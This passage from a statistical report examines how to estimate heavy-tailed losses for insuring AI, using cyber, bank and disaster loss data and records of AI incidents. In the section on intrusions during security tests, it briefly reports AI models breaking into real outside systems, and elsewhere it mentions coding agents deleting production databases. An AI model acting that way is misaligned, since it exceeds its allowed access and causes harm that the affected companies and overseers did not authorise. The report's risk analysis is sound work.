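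When incidents are dependent, the absence of a catastrophe from a sample is also weaker evidence that catastrophes are rare. If each incident independently has a 1/1,000 chance of causing a certain loss, that loss is absent from 37% of samples of 1,000 incidents. If the 1,000 incidents instead fall into 20 groups, and each group has a 1/1,000 chance that a single cause produces the loss in all its incidents, the loss is absent from 98% of samples. The loss contributes the same amount to the mean in both cases.

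Median-of-means needs independent blocks because its proof relies on most blocks not being wrong at once. If the analyst assigns the 1,000 records to blocks at random, one common cause can distort many blocks. Keeping each group of records that share a cause within a single block restores independence but leaves at most 20 blocks. With k blocks, the bound on the failure probability is e^(−k/8), which is 8% for 20 blocks and less than 0.1% for 56. When the variance is infinite, the correlation between losses is generally undefined, and treating each group as one observation is safest.

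The intervals of Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada remain valid when losses depend on earlier ones, as long as each loss has the same expected value given all the earlier losses. Later losses may become more or less variable, for example. The groups above violate this condition, because a large loss raises the expected size of the next loss in the same group.

### Records from systems that have changed

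The constant-mean requirement is also hard to meet when the technology is changing. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada state that their guarantee doesn't extend to an average of means that vary over time. The rule of three likewise assumes that an event is equally likely in every recorded incident.

If the mean changes slowly, the analyst can discard old records, but this leaves a smaller sample. Suppose mean severity rises at a steady rate, N incidents occur each year, and the analyst averages those from the last T years. The average reflects conditions about T/2 years ago, so the error from old data grows in proportion to T. The sampling error of a good estimator shrinks as (N·T)^(−r/(1+r)). If the analyst chooses T to balance these two errors, the total error shrinks only as N^(−r/(1+2r)). With r = 1, halving it takes eight times as many incidents a year, compared with four times when the mean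 is constant. With r = 0.5, it takes 16 times as many instead of eight.

No choice of T helps with an abrupt change. Suppose an AI agent could only draft payments last year but can now send them. Of 1,000 recorded incidents, 900 involve the old version, which could not have emptied an account. If none of the 1,000 emptied an account, applying the rule of three to the full record would put the probability per incident below 0.3%. But only the 100 incidents with the new version are relevant, and they only put the probability below 3%.

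On the day the new version is released, there are no relevant incidents, so the record sets no limit on the probability. The analyst can still use old incidents to estimate the losses that both versions can cause. For losses that only the new version can cause, the analyst has to base the estimate on tests of the system, the amount of money it can access, or comparison with other technologies.

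## Tail measurements from cyber, banking and disaster losses

An analyst with data on few AI incidents can borrow a tail index from a field with a longer loss record, such as cyberattacks, bank errors or industrial disasters. But published indices for cyber losses fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates an infinite mean from a finite one. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure the index in different ways.

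### Hill's estimator and rank regression

Hill's estimator, which dates from 1975, uses only the k losses above a threshold u. If those losses follow a Pareto distribution, log(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The estimator therefore averages the logarithms and takes the reciprocal:

a ≈ k / [log(X₁/u) + … + log(X_k/u)].

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold add up to 5.66, so the estimated tail index is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Doubling the largest loss to $40 million lowers the estimate only to 0.79, although it raises the average loss from $5.7 million to $9.7 million.

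The standard error of a tail index estimate a is about a/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. For an estimate of 0.9, the 95% interval excludes 1 only if k is at least about 310.

In log-log rank regression, the analyst ranks the same losses from largest to smallest and plots the logarithm of each rank against the logarithm of the loss. Under a Pareto distribution, the number of losses of at least x is proportional to x^(−a), so the points lie close to a straight line with slope −a. Subtracting one half from each rank before taking logarithms removes most of the bias in small samples. For the five losses above, the estimate of a is 0.76 with this correction and 0.55 without it. The standard error is about a·√(2/k), so excluding a = 1 requires twice as many losses as with Hill's estimator.

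### Why the threshold matters

Both methods assume that losses above the threshold follow a power law. Setting the threshold too low biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that follow some other pattern, while setting it too high leaves too few losses for a precise estimate.

A lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, which makes the mean 7.4 times the median. In a very large sample, Hill's estimator gives these values:

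| Losses used | Hill's estimate of a |
|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 0.63 |
| Largest 5% | 1.20 |
| Largest 1% | 1.48 |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.81 |

An analyst who used the top half of the losses would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. If the estimated tail exponent keeps rising with the threshold, the true tail is probably lighter than the first estimates suggest.

### Company losses in the Advisen and SAS databases

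*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) measures the tails of cyber losses at companies and public bodies. Its first source, the commercial database Advisen, draws on news reports, court records and government notices, and gives a financial loss for 5,789 incidents since 2001. Its second source, SAS OpRisk Global, covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and a text search found 2,123 cyber events in it.

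Eling and colleagues compared 12 automatic rules for choosing the threshold and kept the two that performed best in simulations, Hall and dAMSE. They separated malicious incidents, such as hacking and theft by employees, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures.

| Financial losses | Threshold rule | Losses above threshold | Hill | Rank regression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
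| Advisen, malicious | Hall | 87 | 0.84 | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Advisen, malicious | dAMSE | 156 | 0.76 | 0.85 (0.66–1.04) |
| Advisen, negligent | Hall | 34 | 0.55 | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| Advisen, negligent | dAMSE | 61 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.35–0.73) |
| SAS, malicious | Hall | 67 | 0.86 | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| SAS, malicious | dAMSE | 136 | 0.70 | 0.84 (0.64–1.04) |
| SAS, negligent | Hall | 43 | 1.12 | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
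| SAS, negligent | dAMSE | 27 | 1.06 | 1.18 (0.55–1.80) |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases, but the evidence for financial losses is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They prefer rank regression because Hill's estimator gave values that were too low in their simulations. Six of the eight rank-regression intervals include 1. Only the intervals for negligent incidents in Advisen lie entirely below 1, and the SAS estimate for the same kind of incident is above 1. Each estimate from the database with thousands of known losses also uses only 34 to 156 of them, while rank regression needs about 620 to distinguish an index of 0.9 from 1.

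The intervals also don't include uncertainty about the threshold, although the choice of rule for setting it can matter more than sampling error. For the number of accounts affected by malicious incidents, the Hall rule gives an index of 0.82 and dAMSE gives 0.64. Because these differed so much, Eling and colleagues tried the next two best rules, which gave 0.84 and 1.29, on opposite sides of 1. They favoured the Hall estimate because it was more consistent with the rest. For negligent incidents, the Hall rule used 2,055 records and gave 0.38, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.41. The other three rules gave 0.62, 0.74 and 0.88, all far above that interval.

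The tail index for cost can differ from the tail index for the number of accounts. If the number of accounts has tail index a, and the cost of an incident grows as that number raised to a power b, the index for cost is a/b. With b = 0.5, an index of 0.84 for accounts becomes 1.68 for cost, and mean cost is finite.

### Late reports

An incident is first noticed 182 days after it occurs, on average, and Advisen enters it in the database another 836 days later. The database therefore undercounts incidents from the most recent years. Eling and colleagues estimated the missing incidents from the pattern of past delays. For example, if 40% of incidents normally reach the database within two years, 200 recorded incidents from two years ago suggest a total of 500. Their model estimates the delays and the underlying trend together, and corrects first for late entry and then for late notice.

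After correction for reporting delays, the number of malicious incidents grows exponentially over two decades. The model lets the delays change over time, which matters because they have been getting longer. According to UNSW Business School's *Data breach reporting crisis*, breaches in California took two quarters to reach a 65% reporting rate in early 2012 and three quarters in late 2021.

The correction applies to the number of incidents but not to their size, because too few records include a financial loss. Expensive incidents may take longer to get a final loss figure, since lawsuits and fines can take years. If so, the recorded severity of recent incidents is too low even after the correction.

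Eling and colleagues also checked whether large losses are overrepresented in their data. They compared incidents in the six months before and after US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and found no clear change in the size of losses or of the companies affected. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because some states had only about ten incidents in each period and the laws cover only personal data.

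Successive versions of *Time dynamics of cyber risk* report different trends in loss severity. The 2022 draft (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning) reported that losses had recently become smaller. The 2023 draft reports no significant change, and the abstract of a later version reports a shift towards larger losses from malicious incidents since 2018. All three describe the heavy tail as persistent, but the 2023 draft gives conflicting accounts of the tail's trend. The introduction says that the tail index for malicious incidents is falling, while the results section says that it rose slightly for financial losses.

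### Complaints to the French Gendarmerie

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion about the mean. They studied cybercrime complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities in France. Of 208,037 complaints between July 2015 and April 2019, 60,985 included a positive amount of damage. The median damage was €522, the mean was €3,477 and the largest was €8.07 million. Most victims appear to have been individuals, and about 87% of the recorded amounts came from fraud.

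The researchers checked the 1,100 largest amounts against the written complaints, the kind of audit described earlier for contaminated records. Most of the few errors they found came from a missing decimal point, which could turn €500.00 into €50,000.

Dacorogna and colleagues use an algorithm that fits a lognormal to ordinary losses and a power-law tail to large ones, and estimates the threshold between them in the same fit. The estimated threshold is about €10,000, and a = 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26. They conclude that the mean is finite, which they call a necessary condition for insuring the risk.

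The narrow range overstates the certainty. It comes from refitting the model ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data, so it measures how stable the algorithm is but not whether another method would give a similar result. The paper also reports results from standard methods on the same complaints. The last column of the table gives the average of the worst 0.23% of losses under each fit, as a multiple of the overall mean. The observed multiple is 114.

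| Method | Share of losses above threshold | Tail index a | Average of worst 0.23%, as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.4% | 1.02 | not reported |
| Hill, with the algorithm's threshold | 3.4% | 1.04 | not reported |
| Dacorogna and colleagues' algorithm | 3.4% | 1.24 | 132 |
| Danielsson's rule | 2.6% | 1.15 | 373 |
| AMSE rule | 2.5% | 1.17 | 331 |
| Hall's rule, lower threshold | 0.55% | 1.37 | 159 |
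| Reiss and Thomas's rule | 0.4% | 1.47 | 130 |
| Hall's rule, higher threshold | 0.23% | 1.61 | 119 |

With a threshold of €10,000, the two standard estimates of the tail index are too close to 1 to show whether the mean loss is finite. The 95% range for the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.97 to 1.08. For the Hill estimate, the paper gives a range equivalent to 0.73 to 1.82, but the usual standard error for two to three thousand losses would give only about 1.0 to 1.1.

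The higher thresholds provide better evidence for a finite mean. As the threshold rises, the standard methods' estimates of the tail index rise steadily from about 1.0 to 1.6, much as they would for a lognormal distribution. About 140 losses lie above the highest threshold, giving an approximate 95% interval of 1.3 to 1.9. The fits with high thresholds also come closest to the observed average of the worst losses. A finite mean is therefore likely for this population, although the exact index is uncertain.

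### What trimming does to the index

In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) used Advisen losses grouped by industry to examine how much conclusions about insurability depend on a few doubtful records. They argue that totals in the billions are often rounded and that companies may never pay the full amount a court awards.

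Some of their fits without trimming use the smallest recorded loss as the threshold, which is far too low. For finance and insurance, that loss is $10 and the maximum likelihood index is 0.107. Under a Pareto distribution with those values, one incident in 15 would cost more than $1 trillion, but the largest of the sector's 1,027 recorded losses was $460 million.

Peters and colleagues then applied a trimmed version of Hill's estimator. It removes the k₀ largest losses and counts the largest remaining one k₀ + 1 times, because each removed loss was at least that large. It then divides the sum of the logarithms by k − k₀ instead of k. In the five-loss example, removing the $20 million loss changes the index from 0.88 to 0.99. Unlike a trimmed mean, this estimator is unbiased if the losses follow a Pareto distribution. A large and lasting change after trimming therefore suggests that the largest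 losses don't fit the same power law as the rest.

In finance and insurance, and in administrative services, the index rose above 1 as soon as the researchers trimmed any losses. In information, professional services and public administration, the tail stayed heavy, but the estimates depended strongly on the settings.

To show the effect on prices, they calculated the most that a cautious company worth $1 billion would pay for insurance covering losses up to 10% of its wealth. Trimming lowered this premium by up to 86% for finance and insurance, 93% for administrative services and more than 99% for the other three sectors. Some of the drop may come from fitting only the upper tail, since the untrimmed estimates include fits to the whole sample.

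These results show how sensitive prices are to the largest records, but they don't show that those records are wrong. A rounded figure of $2 billion may still be roughly right. The premiums are finite for any tail index because the policy has a limit.

### Why the cyber studies disagree

The French complaints and the company databases describe different kinds of losses. An individual can rarely lose more than their savings and whatever they can borrow, while a company can lose data on millions of customers in one incident. The largest French loss was €8.07 million, and the largest in Peters and colleagues' data was $5 billion. A finite mean for losses in the French complaints therefore doesn't imply a finite mean for losses in the company databases.

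The definition of a loss also differs. The French figures record the damage victims declared to an officer. Advisen's totals can include fines, legal fees, compensation and lost business income, some of which grow with the number of customers affected. The definition of a cyber incident matters too. The SAS sample in Eling and colleagues' 2022 draft included a money-laundering case at the Bank of China that cost more than $10 billion, about a tenth of the sample's total losses.

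Selection may matter even more. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found a non-zero loss for only 4,667 (3.5%) of 132,126 Advisen incidents. About 83% of the incidents occurred in the United States, and the researchers assume that many more incidents are missing from the database because companies prefer not to report them.

If larger losses are more likely to become public, the recorded tail is too heavy. If the chance that a loss of size x enters the database is proportional to x^c over the range of the data, losses with a true tail index of a have a recorded index of a − c. For example, if a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to appear, c is 0.30, and a true index of 1.2 is recorded as 0.9. If companies instead settle their largest losses in secret, the recorded tail is too light. A fixed reporting floor, such as the $100,000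 minimum in SAS, raises the average recorded loss but does not change the index of a Pareto tail.

The company data are therefore compatible with both a finite and an infinite mean. For malicious incidents, the rank-regression intervals for the tail index run from about 0.6 to 1.3 before allowing for selection or the choice of threshold. An analyst who needs a single tail index for cyber risk would have to choose it on other grounds.

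### Bank losses

Moscadelli's 2004 study for the Bank of Italy used more than 40,000 operational losses, such as fraud, processing errors, system failures and legal penalties, from 89 banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had collected the data. Moscadelli divided the losses into eight lines of business and estimated a tail index for each. The indices ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1.

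These losses came from the banks' own reports, so they depend less on news coverage than Advisen's do. But the collection covered only one year, and combining banks of very different sizes can make the tail look heavier. For comparison, Eling and colleagues analyze 18,287 non-cyber operational losses from the SAS database. With the Hall rule, rank regression gives a tail index of 1.05 for malicious events and 1.11 for negligent ones, and both intervals include 1. These samples are much larger than those for cyber losses, but the estimates are still too close to 1 to settle whether the mean is finite.

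### Nuclear accidents and natural disasters

Studies of nuclear accidents report lower indices, around 0.6 to 0.7. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger's 2013 analysis of 99 accidents found an index of about 0.7. If the estimate used all 99 losses, Hill's standard error would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84, which excludes 1. But a few accidents account for most of the recorded damage, and their cost depends on whether the analyst includes evacuation, long-term illness and replacement electricity.

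Dacorogna and colleagues report that insurers commonly use a tail index between 1.2 and 2 for windstorms and floods, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for earthquakes. Financial market risks have lighter tails, with indices between 2 and 4. Cyber losses resemble natural disaster losses in a quantile comparison. The loss that only one French complaint in 200 exceeds is 25 times the mean, compared with about 20 times for windstorms and floods and 30 times for earthquakes.

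### How closely these losses resemble those from AI

Malicious cyber incidents are the closest match for AI misuse, because attackers who use AI to break into a company want the same money and data as other attackers, and the company would count its losses in the same way. But most of the records predate AI agents that can carry out an attack with little human help, which could let one attacker reach many more victims at once. Advisen generally assigns events to individual organisations, apart from two categories for widespread incidents, so a single campaign against 1,000 companies may appear as 1,000 moderate losses. An insurer that covers many of those companies needs to estimate the tail of the combined loss, which could be much heavier than the tail of the individual losses.

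Bank operational losses are a better guide to accidents with AI agents that make payments or trades. In both cases, someone has delegated authority over money, and an error can continue until a control stops it. Payment limits and account balances cap many losses in both cases. The main difference is speed, because an agent can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices. Negligent cyber incidents resemble other AI accidents, such as the disclosure of customer data. Their estimated tail index ranges from 0.54 to 1.18 depending on the database and threshold rule, so these estimates are little help in determining whether the mean is finite.

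Nuclear accidents resemble AI accidents mainly where an AI system controls dangerous physical equipment and a small failure can set off larger ones. An index of 0.7 from reactors is weak evidence about software errors, because reactors are few, fixed in place and strictly regulated, while companies can deploy the same AI model in thousands of settings within days. Natural disasters resemble failures of a widely used AI model in that a single event can damage many policyholders at once. Unlike storms, however, people who misuse AI can adapt to safeguards by looking for gaps in them.

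## What the records of AI incidents show about losses

Records of AI losses were still sparse in late 2026, so tail indices from other fields serve as a substitute. The records come from public incident databases, lawsuits, insurance claims and disclosures by AI developers. Together they cover thousands of events but contain few dollar amounts, and those amounts measure different things. Nobody appears to have published a tail index fitted to actual AI losses.

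### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. In that incident, a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The abuse was serious, but the harm is hard to value in dollars, and the technology seems to have worked as designed. The OECD's monitor, which lists the Lobstar Wilde transfer, also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

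Recorded AI incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024, then by 48% to 453 in 2025. These counts come from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and are cited in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so incidents per dollar spent fell by over 60%.

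AI may have become safer per use, but the ratio is weak evidence of that. The MIT count covers many kinds of AI and user, while the spending figure covers only businesses and frontier systems. Journalists may also report a smaller share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. Estimating the frequency of incidents requires data on how often people used the systems, which a list of incidents doesn't include.

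### RAND's 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

The research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, on 16 September 2026. Romanosky and Robinson examined insurers' filings, incident databases, federal lawsuits and state laws, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). On 1 October, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. RAND's counts are identical, so the two articles evidently describe the same study and aren't independent evidence.

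RAND took 713 public incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from the AI Incident Database and 249 generative AI lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) allege intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. Neither collection is a random sample of AI failures, and RAND cautions that confirmation of the incidents is incomplete.

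These percentages are shares of cases rather than of dollars lost, so a fake video that fooled nobody counts as much as one used to empty a bank account. It is unclear how many of the cases have a known dollar value. Sellers notes that companies using AI in their ordinary business, the likely buyers of insurance for AI agents, rarely appear in the data.

Even if every case had a dollar value, a single tail index for the whole collection could mislead. RAND identifies six root causes, ranging from model error and security weaknesses to fraud and bad management, and each may have its own tail. Suppose losses had a tail index of 3 for the 84% of incidents that involve misinformation and deepfakes and 1.1 for the other 16%, with a minimum loss of $1,000 in both groups. The mean loss would be about $3,020, and the 16% would contribute 58% of it. If the smaller group's index were 0.9, the mean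 for the whole collection would be infinite, however small that group's share of incidents.

### Settlements, jury awards and stolen money

Lawsuits are growing faster than recorded incidents, though from a low base. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US suits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026.

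Allianz's report lists 115 intellectual property suits by artists and media companies against AI developers up to mid-2026, while RAND's figure of 150 also includes suits over improper training.

Few of these suits have produced a monetary figure. The table lists some of the largest published figures for AI-related losses. The first two come from EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) and the others from Hinton.

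| Amount | Event | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Authors' copyright claims against the AI developer Anthropic, 2025 | A settlement |
| More than $240 million | Fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, 2025 verdict | A jury award |
| £20 million | Deepfake video call that deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup, 2024 | Money stolen from one company |
| $893 million | AI-related cybercrime against Americans, 2025 | A year's total for many victims |

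Settlements can make the tail of recorded losses lighter than the tail of the losses that companies were exposed to, because they replace the uncertain outcome of a trial with a fixed payment. Suppose plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning $10 billion, and a trial would cost each side $50 million. If both sides agree on the odds and care only about the average outcome, the defendant gains by paying anything less than $1.05 billion, and the plaintiffs gain by accepting anything above $950 million. A settlement of $1 billion would then replace a 90% chance of no award and a 10% chance of a $10 billion award.

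The $1.5 billion also doesn't measure how much income the authors lost. US copyright law lets owners claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving a financial loss, and the threat of those damages affects how much a defendant will pay to settle. The claims concerned pirated copies of many books, so an analyst could treat the settlement as one incident or as one incident per book. Expected loss is the same either way if frequency and severity use the same definition of an incident, but the tail index could be very different.

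A jury award depends on what the law allows victims to recover. It can include punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate victims, and a judge or appeal court can reduce it later. In the Tesla case, the jury found the company partly responsible for the crash. The award against one defendant may therefore be larger or smaller than the economic damage from the crash, which includes lost output, damaged property, medical care and other resources used.

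The size of a loss also depends on who is estimating it. Arup lost the full £20 million, and its insurer would count any part that the policy covered. A government estimating the cost to society might exclude most of the £20 million, because the money went to the thieves and still exists, but would include the costs of investigation and prevention.

The FBI's $893 million total is closer to an annual expected loss, since it combines frequency and severity. But it doesn't show the tail, because the total would be the same whether 893 people lost $1 million each or 893,000 people lost $1,000 each.

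Hill's estimator, applied to the three individual events with Arup's loss (about $25 million) as the threshold, gives a tail index of 0.31. This figure is worthless because it uses only the two larger amounts, which measure different things and became well known because they were so large.

### Claims under other kinds of insurance

Insurance claims should be better evidence, because an insurer has checked the loss and paid a definite amount. An insurer also knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate how often claims occur. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders to examine where AI has increased claims and where it hasn't yet.

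AI losses are hard to find among insurance claims. Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that insurers record many of them under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' insurance (which covers executives against lawsuits from shareholders and others). Most insurers aren't set up to track AI's role in claims, and employees often use AI tools without approval or documentation. RAND found that most policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, which gives insurers little reason to record them separately.

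Allianz proposes sorting AI losses by cause into four categories:

- **Direct AI loss:** an AI system causes the harm through a wrong action or output. In one case, the victim of a truck crash claims that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.
- **AI-related loss:** AI is a major factor, but the loss comes from a wider legal or management problem, such as a suit by shareholders who accuse executives of exaggerating a company's AI capabilities.
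- **AI-accelerated loss:** criminals use AI to make an attack or fraud more effective, as in the Arup case.
- **AI-dependency loss:** something else causes the initial failure, but reliance on AI makes it longer or more expensive.

One of Allianz's cases shows how hard the last category is to measure. A cyber-related outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, which used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Distribution centres switched to paper, and workers picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, judges that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

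Suppose such an outage cost $10 million but would have cost $3 million at a company with a good manual backup, so dependence on AI accounts for $7 million of the loss. An insurer would record no AI loss if it filed the whole claim under cyber, and $10 million if it filed the claim under AI. Finding the correct figure requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which a claims file doesn't normally contain.

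Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. It also expects cases such as vehicle accidents and shareholder suits to cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Hinton reads this as the cost of each case, but the figure in the press release could also be the total. Either way, it is a projection rather than an amount insurers have paid.

Confirmed AI losses are not among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance claims, yet AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks. Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". The true total is probably higher because some losses are misclassified and lawsuits are slow, but the press release does not estimate by how much. Allianz sells insurance, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking the risk seriously.

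According to the press release, an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that goes as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as an incident that the company contains early. Estimating a tail index from this comparison would also require the share of attacks that get that far. Under a Pareto distribution, the index would be 0.67 if one attack in 100 cost at least 1,000 times the minimum, 1 if one in 1,000 did, and 1.33 if one in 10,000 did. The mean would be infinite in the first two cases and finite in the third, so the comparison is compatible with either.

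### Intrusions during security tests

Some of the most serious AI events of 2026 have little or no recorded loss. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

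The known number of such events depends heavily on what developers disclose. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of announcements by AI companies in the months after an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By late September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited a report by the news site Axios of tens of thousands of AI agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Only days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of "dozens". Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

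An intrusion can cost a company money even when no loss is recorded. The company has to investigate, repair its systems and perhaps inform customers, and much of that cost is counted as ordinary staff time. Who would have to pay is also unsettled. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) contrasts these cases with the Justice Department's long experience of prosecuting human hackers. There may be no amount to record until somebody brings a successful claim.

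Including these near misses raises the frequency of incidents and lowers their mean severity. Suppose public databases list 450 incidents in a year with an average loss of $1 million, and developers' logs contain another 20,000 with no loss. Expected loss is $450 million a year with or without the near misses, but including them raises the frequency to 20,450 and lowers mean severity to about $22,000. An analyst who multiplied the combined frequency by the average loss from the public databases would get more than $20 billion, about 45 times too much.

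Recording more near misses does not lower the limit they place on the number of catastrophes per year. By the rule of three from the earlier discussion of unseen losses, 20,000 independent incidents without a catastrophe would limit the probability of one to about 0.015% per incident. If another 20,000 incidents occurred the next year, that limit would still allow three catastrophes. Recording more near misses lowers the limit per incident but raises the number of incidents by the same factor.

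The details of each event are more informative than the number of events. Knowing what access a model gained, what it could have done with that access and which safeguard stopped it can help an investigator estimate the loss that nearly happened, though this estimate is a judgement rather than a recorded loss. Because the intrusions occurred in security tests, they are a poor guide to how often an agent that handles invoices would break into another company's system.

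### Shared models and dependent losses

Two companies in different industries may suffer losses at the same time because they use the same AI model. RAND lists several ways this can happen. An attack can exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, or a failure at one model provider can reach all its customers. A court ruling can also make a widespread practice unlawful at many companies at once, perhaps years after they adopted it.

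Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the effect on an insurer. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and every customer's expected loss is M instead of its usual value m. Apart from the shared failure, the losses are independent. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q·(1 − q)·(M − m)².

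The formula follows from the law of large numbers. With many customers, the average is close to m in a normal year and close to M in a year with a shared failure. Adding customers brings the average closer to m or M, but doesn't change whether a shared failure occurs.

Suppose the chance of a shared failure, q, is 1% a year, and the average loss per customer is m = $10,000 in a year without one and M = $1 million in a year with one. The expected annual loss is then $19,900 per customer. Even with a million customers, the standard deviation of the average loss is about $98,500, nearly five times the expected loss. Ten years of records have about a 90% chance of containing no shared failure, in which case the loss estimated from them would be about $10,000, roughly half the true value.

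Public databases make this dependence hard to see. An editor might enter one model failure as a single incident, or as hundreds of incidents at companies that don't mention which model they used. Three providers account for most deployments, so an extreme case treats all records as belonging to three groups. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the formula for grouped records given earlier implies that even a very large database contains no more information about the mean than six independent losses. With a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 300. Losses from routine errors are probably weakly correlated, and losses from failures of the underlying model are probably strongly correlated, but nobody has the data to measure either correlation.

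### Old records, new systems

The AI systems behind the records are also changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, or increases eightfold in a year. They argue that actuarial models will always lag behind. The worst recorded incidents have gone from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026.

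Lawsuits are also shifting from how developers build AI systems to how those systems act after deployment, according to an analysis by the consulting firm J.S. Held reported in Carolino (2026), *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*. RAND's figures are compatible with this shift because they cover all the suits in the database, most of which concern training. A tail fitted to past settlements would mainly reflect copyright disputes, while courts are turning to losses from deployed systems.

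Xu and colleagues state that histories of closed insurance claims don't yet exist for AI agents. Some accidents are known, such as coding agents deleting companies' production databases, but there are too few settled claims to base insurance prices on. The researchers therefore tested their pricing method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. They used written rules to convert each agent's actions into a dollar loss, based on assumptions about the customer's assets and the insurance contract.

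On the simulated customers, their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. This shows that information about what an agent did can improve prices if the assumed losses are right. The result provides no evidence about the real tail, because the researchers chose the severities themselves. Their main theorem also assumes that no claim can exceed a fixed amount B, which guarantees a finite mean. All else equal, the number of episodes the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of B, so doubling the largest possible claim requires 16 times as many episodes.

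Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their private claims with public reports in a shared database, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, so that a real fit becomes possible. Distinguishing a tail index of 0.9 from 1 with Hill's estimator takes about 310 large losses, which would have to be independent and measured in the same way. If collecting them took three years and the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, the newest losses would come from agents that could complete tasks about 500 times as long as the agents behind the oldest losses could.

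## Extending the tail beyond the largest recorded loss

Tail extrapolation uses the largest recorded losses to estimate how bad unrecorded ones could be, whereas truncation and median-of-means limit their influence on the estimate. The analyst averages the losses below a threshold, fits a model to those above it, and uses the model to calculate the tail's contribution to the mean. The estimate then accounts for losses larger than any in the record, provided that the pattern among the large recorded losses continues beyond them.

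### The generalized Pareto distribution

The usual model for the tail is the generalized Pareto distribution. It describes the excess, which is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold u. When the tail is heavy,

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β is in dollars, and the shape ξ equals 1/a, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. An ordinary Pareto loss fits this formula exactly, with β = u/a.

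Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved the theorem that justifies the model. As Chen and Wang explain, generalized Pareto distributions are the only possible limits, apart from trivial ones, for the excess over a rising threshold. A large class of distributions has such a limit, so an analyst can use the model without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. But the theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. It also concerns the probabilities of excesses, and two distributions can have nearly the same probabilities but very different means, as the earlier examples with $1 trillion losses showed.

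Integrating the formula over all y gives the mean excess:

mean excess = β/(1 − ξ), if ξ is below 1.

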